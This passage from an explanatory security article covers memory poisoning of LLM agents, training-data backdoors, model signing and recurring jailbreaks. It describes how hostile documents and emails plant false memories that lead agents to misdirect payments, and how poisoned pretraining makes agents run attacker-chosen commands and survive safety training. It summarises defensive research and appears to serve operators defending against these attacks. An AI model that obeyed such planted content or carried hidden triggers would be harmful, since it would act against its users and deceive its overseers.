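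Rehberger had reported the image flaw in April 2023. OpenAI added a check on image addresses that December, but only in the web version. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant memories, OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in June, and in September OpenAI fixed the Mac app to stop it leaking data through images. Web pages and documents could still plant memories, so Rehberger advised users to review theirs regularly.

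ChatGPT now offers temporary chats, which don't create memories and can be set not to use existing ones. Like starting Tails without unlocking its persistent storage, this setting avoids a bad memory without deleting it.

### How often poisoning works

Researchers call this kind of attack *memory poisoning*. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested it on six models in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), using 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant. The documents included news articles, legal filings and program code. The attacker controlled only the document and had no access to the memory or to any later conversation.

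The researchers separately measured whether the system saved the false memory, whether it retrieved the memory in a new conversation, and whether the model then acted on it. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories about a user's preferences or beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of those, but only 6.5% of memories meant to change how an agent used its tools.

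A separate model that selected relevant memories chose the false one in 90% to 98% of conversations on a related subject, but in only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. In related agent tasks, models with the false memory in their context acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. With all three steps combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. A poisoned memory can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, then strongly affect what the agent does when a related subject comes up.

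The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of the 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These rates are probably higher than an attacker would normally get, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments.

Their defences were mostly extra instructions telling the model not to save memories from outside documents. The best-tuned version reduced the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved these memories from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% once the attacker could adapt to the new instructions. With another version, which also marked outside text as untrusted, Kimi saved only about 3%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved more than half.

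*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmful content stays in an agent's memory, whether it leads to the intended harm, and whether the agent can clean up afterwards. In one example, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. The agent saves the instructions without the date and sends a payment to the wrong account in July. Across 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%.

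For the clean-up, the agent received a general request to repair its memory, without being told which entry was bad. It removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% without also deleting good memories. The results ranged from 21% to 93% between combinations of agent and memory system, and no memory system was safest with every agent. An operator can't assume that a memory system that did well with one agent will do well with another.

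### Four memory policies

| Policy | How long a poisoned entry can act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Only while it is in the current conversation | The agent can't build on earlier work |
| Memory erased after each task | Until the task ends | The agent has to relearn the same things |
| Memory reviewed and signed before reuse | Not at all if the review catches it | Reviewers' time, and good entries wrongly rejected |
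| Dated snapshots | Until somebody finds it and restores an older copy | Everything saved since that copy |

An agent without long-term memory performs much worse when a job depends on facts from an earlier session. *AstroMemBench* (2026) tested agents that operate spacecraft. Within one session, adding either of two external memory systems raised scores by about five points. After a restart, the same systems raised scores by 54.6 and 38.3 points, because the agent could no longer consult its earlier conversation.

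An agent whose memory is erased after each task can keep notes during a long job but starts the next one without them. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured what agents lose this way in machine-learning research. Five models worked through series of related tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation and files from task to task. In the other, it started each task with a new session and an empty folder.

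The agents that started afresh were slower. A quarter of the way through the time limit, their best solutions scored on average 24 points lower on a 100-point scale, but by the end the gap was 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points lower without its history, while the other four models' final scores changed by no more than a point. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher without it.

Memory can also mislead an agent without an attack. In one case, detailed notes from earlier tasks led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of model. However, each series had only three to five tasks, and Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. An agent that has worked on the same project for months could lose more if its memory is erased.

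**Memory reviewed and signed before reuse.** *SMSR* (2026) proposes adding a tag to each memory when the system saves it:

tag = HMAC(secret key, content ‖ session ‖ time)

HMAC uses a hash function and a secret key to compute a tag for each memory, and only someone with the key can produce a valid tag. The system ignores any memory whose tag is missing or wrong. This stops an intruder who writes directly to the database. But if someone steals the key and the operator has to change it, all older memories become invalid.

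In the attacks above, the agent itself saved the false memory, so a system that signed every entry would have signed that one too. As *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, signing has the same limit here as with boot images, so protection has to come from reviewing entries before signing them.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an automatic review. They first attacked office assistants by email and calendar invitation. About 98% of the harmful messages entered memory, and about 60% of the attacks succeeded later. In the middle of the three settings for their defence, a language model scores each proposed memory from 0 to 1 on four measures, and a program combines the scores:

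usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The system saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from an untrusted email has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the system rejects it.

But contact details have a type score of only 0.1. Torres and colleagues describe an attack in which an email gives a false new address for a coworker. If the email came from an untrusted sender, the address's risk would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model also rated the address as essential for future work but unreliable, its usefulness would be 0.6, and the system would save it. The strictest setting checks for entries that could redirect messages, and an optional second check examines memories when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues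 report that the defence greatly reduced successful attacks while only slightly reducing the assistants' usefulness.

A reviewer can judge an entry more easily if its origin is recorded. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing each memory with an expiry date and a record of the session that produced it, so that operators can isolate everything from a compromised session. The expiry date would also have prevented the late payment in Chen and colleagues' example. *MemLineage* (2026) also records which earlier entries each memory came from, and blocks sensitive actions that rely too heavily on an untrusted source, even if the agent has since summarised that source in its own words.

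In Anthropic's service, memory stores are writable by default, but a developer can attach one as read-only, and the sandbox then rejects any attempt to change it. Staff can put reviewed notes in a read-only store and let the agent write new ones to a separate store. Anthropic recommends read-only access for anything the agent doesn't need to change.

Dated snapshots let the operator return an agent's memory to an earlier state after discovering that it was poisoned. They don't prevent poisoning or restrict what the agent remembers from day to day. Anthropic's service saves a version of a memory each time it changes and keeps the versions for 30 days, with the most recent ones kept for longer. No single command restores old versions, so the operator has to retrieve the old text of each affected memory and write it back.

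### Choosing a snapshot

Suppose a company copies an agent's entire memory every day at 02:00 and keeps each copy for 30 days. At 15:00 on 1 June, the agent reads a hostile document and saves a false memory. The table compares what happens if staff discover the false memory 12 days later, at 15:00 on 13 June, or 40 days later, at 15:00 on 11 July.

| | Found after 12 days | Found after 40 days |
|---|---|---|
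| Copies still available | 15 May to 13 June | 12 June to 11 July |
| Copies made before the poisoning | 18 | 0 |
| Copies that contain the false memory | 12 | 30 |
| Latest clean copy | 1 June, 02:00 | None |
| What restoring it would lose | 12 days and 13 hours of memories | No clean copy to restore |

In the first case, the staff have to restore the copy from 1 June, because the copy from the day before the discovery still contains the false memory. If the agent saves 20 memories a day, they lose about 250 entries to get rid of one. They can recover most of the others by keeping the poisoned memory store offline, comparing it with the clean copy and reviewing only the differences.

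In the second case, even the oldest copy was made ten days after the poisoning. The staff can either erase the whole memory, which may hold years of work, or try to remove only the harmful entries.

A recovery test in *memorywire* (2026) suggests how to remove harmful entries from an agent's memory. Researchers planted 30 such entries and scored seven clean-up methods from 0 to 1, with credit for keeping good entries and preventing the bad ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64. A tool that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the false entries looked like ordinary facts. Deleting by source works only if the system was already recording where each memory came from before the attack.

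To be sure of having a clean copy, the company has to keep copies for at least

time before discovery + time between copies

Keeping daily copies of an agent's memory for 30 days leaves a clean copy available for up to 29 days after a malicious memory is planted. Discovery can easily take longer. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes planted memories that do nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and some people discuss their taxes with an assistant only once a year.

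Keeping a few older copies is cheap. The largest store that Anthropic allows has 2,000 memories of 100 kilobytes each, or 200 megabytes. Thirty daily copies and twelve monthly ones would take up

42 × 200 MB = 8.4 GB

If the company made its monthly copies on the first of each month, it would have a clean one from 1 June and lose about 40 days of memories instead of all of them. But old copies also contain personal information, so when a user asks for something to be deleted, the company must delete it from every copy.

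Restoring the main store may not fully remove a bad entry either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a deleted entry can survive in compressed copies. Anthropic offers a process that condenses a store into a new, separate one, which would not change if the original were restored. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing everything derived from the bad entry, including summaries, and applies the same approach to adapters.

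Restoring an earlier snapshot also makes the agent forget what it has done since. If it paid an invoice on 5 June and the staff restore its memory from 1 June, it may pay the invoice again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, identifies this risk and reports that only 27 of the works offered any way to roll back. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping a separate log of payments, messages and other irreversible actions, and having the agent check it before acting.

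## When the saved model was already faulty

An operator can remove a poisoned memory by restoring a copy made before the attack. A model's weights may have no such copy, because a fault can enter during training, before anyone saves the first version. Every reset then restores the fault along with the rest of the model.

### A backdoor planted with 250 documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can publish text that plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or feature, the *trigger*. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested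 that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025).

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training text. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models.

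To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, the 250 documents contained

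250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when the researchers increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

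Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, however, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch to German.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

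In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and training against inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases the last method taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

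Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which an outsider usually can't do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method available to outsiders. They poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to train three small models, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, the agents could run a command the attacker had chosen. With a trigger that looked like an ordinary part of a request, the four-billion-weight agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-weight agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-weight agent.

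Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned four-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and the poisoned agents almost never ran the command without the trigger.

But 0.1% is far more poison than Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used a rarer trigger, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and they did only one training run. So it is still unclear whether a few hundred documents could plant a reliable backdoor in an agent.

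Training on clean data sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred and rejected answers switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points to a specialised method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. A developer can't assume a model is clean just because its safety training used clean data, but a known type of backdoor may be removable.

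### Clean data can strengthen poisoned data

Checking each batch of training data separately would not always prevent the problem, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on 100,000 lists written for Michael, with no ordinary ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

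In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so training can't separate their effects, and it tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without any sign of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for this:

share of the behaviour learned = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones of the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives

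- no clean examples: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 3%
- 100,000 clean examples: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 76%

The researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the close match with the German experiment is weak evidence for the explanation.

They found a smaller effect with harmful behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating on a test, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When all the examples showed cheating, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were harmful in other ways, compared with 4.3% before training. The figure was 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were clean.

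Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and data the researchers built for the purpose, and they covered only fine-tuning. Even so, they give operators a reason to test the finished model before it goes into the boot image, whatever checks its training data has passed.

### What a model signature covers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. In June the group made the signature format a formal specification, described by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing and checking work as follows:

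1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, and lists each file's path with its hash. It can hash a very large file in pieces. By default it skips files belonging to Git, a version-control program.
2. The publisher signs the list, so a single signature covers the whole model.
3. The tool saves the list and signature in a separate file and leaves the model as it was.
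4. The recipient tells the tool which signer to expect. The tool checks the signature, hashes the model's files again and compares them with the list. One mismatch makes the check fail.

According to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), Sigstore's tool lets the publisher sign with an ordinary private key, but anyone who steals that key can sign models too. By default, the tool uses a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the certificate is tied to the identity of a developer or an automated training job, and a public log records each signing. A company that watches the log can notice a signature it didn't intend.

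A valid signature shows that someone with control of a particular key or identity signed these exact files, and that the files haven't changed since. As with a boot image, it doesn't show that the contents are safe. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the IETF, adds that a signature doesn't cover the origin of the training data or the model's answers. A developer who had unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the model in good faith, and the signature would pass verification at every reset.

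Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue just before publication. An insider could still alter a model between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Publishers can also sign statements about how they trained a model or how it scored on a test. The recipient then knows who made the statement but still has to decide whether to believe it.

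### Where servers check the model

CoSAI advises operators to check a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines where these checks can run in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes.

| How the weights reach the server | Can Kubernetes tie them to an approved hash before start-up? | Does the machine keep a copy for the next start? |
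|---|---|---|
| In a container image that runs beside the server | Yes | Yes |
| In a container image attached as a read-only volume | Yes | Yes |
| In a container image that KServe's own program downloads | No | No |
| As ordinary files from cloud storage or a model hub | No | No |

Kliukovkin judges from KServe's documentation and defaults that most operators use ordinary files, but doesn't count how many check signatures. KServe doesn't verify these files, so if somebody has replaced the weights in storage, the server starts with the replacement. An add-on can check signatures, but operators have to set it up for each service. IBM still calls signing its own models experimental and gives users a command to run by hand.

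Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download program, and in July 2026 the project was still reviewing the proposal. The check would add little delay if it ran during the download. Hashing 140 gigabytes that way added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%.

The proposed check would still miss some resets because it runs only when Kubernetes first sets up the server's group of containers. If only the model server restarts, it loads the files already on the machine without another check, unless it hashes them in memory as Li and colleagues' server does. An attacker who controls the storage could also supply an older model with a valid signature. Operators can prevent this by specifying the exact hash they expect instead of accepting any model the publisher has signed.

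Attaching the model as a read-only volume suits frequent resets better. A server with a 140-gigabyte test file was ready in 11.7 seconds when a copy was already on the machine, but took 40.7 minutes when it had to download the file again. These times don't include loading a large model into a GPU, because the test file was mostly random data.

### Why the same jailbreak works again

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A reset restores the same weights, so an attacker who sends the same prompt has the same chance of success as before, much as a flaw in a live CD's browser returns at each start. If a prompt works 5% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 60 attempts is

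1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

and it makes no difference how many resets take place in between. Resets can even help the attacker, if the list of blocked accounts is in the overlay and disappears with it.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training is often shallow. This training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and a small part of the model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. If a prompt gets the model past its usual opening refusal, the model may therefore give the rest of the answer.

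To correct the fault permanently, developers can retrain the model, change its standing instructions or add a filter. If the model, instructions and filter are all part of the boot image, somebody must test, sign and approve a new image before verifiers will accept the correction. Operators could update the filter's rules within minutes if they stored them outside the image, but an intruder might also be able to change them there, and a reset wouldn't restore them.

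A retrained model also needs to be tested on more than the jailbreak prompt, because a small update can have large effects. *Beyond Safe Data* cites findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Once the new image is in service, the operator has to revoke the old one, or a rollback will make the jailbreak work again.

### What a fixed model makes possible

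The same permanence helps defenders, because if the model never changes in use, a test result remains relevant after every reset. A model that kept learning in use would soon have different weights on each machine, and operators would have to test every copy repeatedly. Anthropic also describes poisoning as somewhat "defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model.

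Researchers can examine a fixed model for backdoors in several ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. The models had up to 14 billion weights. The scanner may miss triggers that vary with context. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases related to the trigger in two backdoored models. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator somewhere to start.

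Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It was less reliable against backdoors trained to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

None of these methods can prove that a model has no backdoor. But an operator who keeps the exact weights can re-examine them when a better method appears, and rerun the inputs from an incident to see whether the model or something around it was at fault. Developers can also give the old and new versions the same prompts and look for unexpected differences.

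If a model turns out to be harmful, its publisher can announce its hash, and operators can configure their servers to reject any model with that hash. This doesn't catch versions that other people have fine-tuned, because their hashes differ. CoSAI recommends that each new version's signature also identify the model it came from, so that operators can find versions derived from a faulty model. This works only if the people who make those versions sign them.
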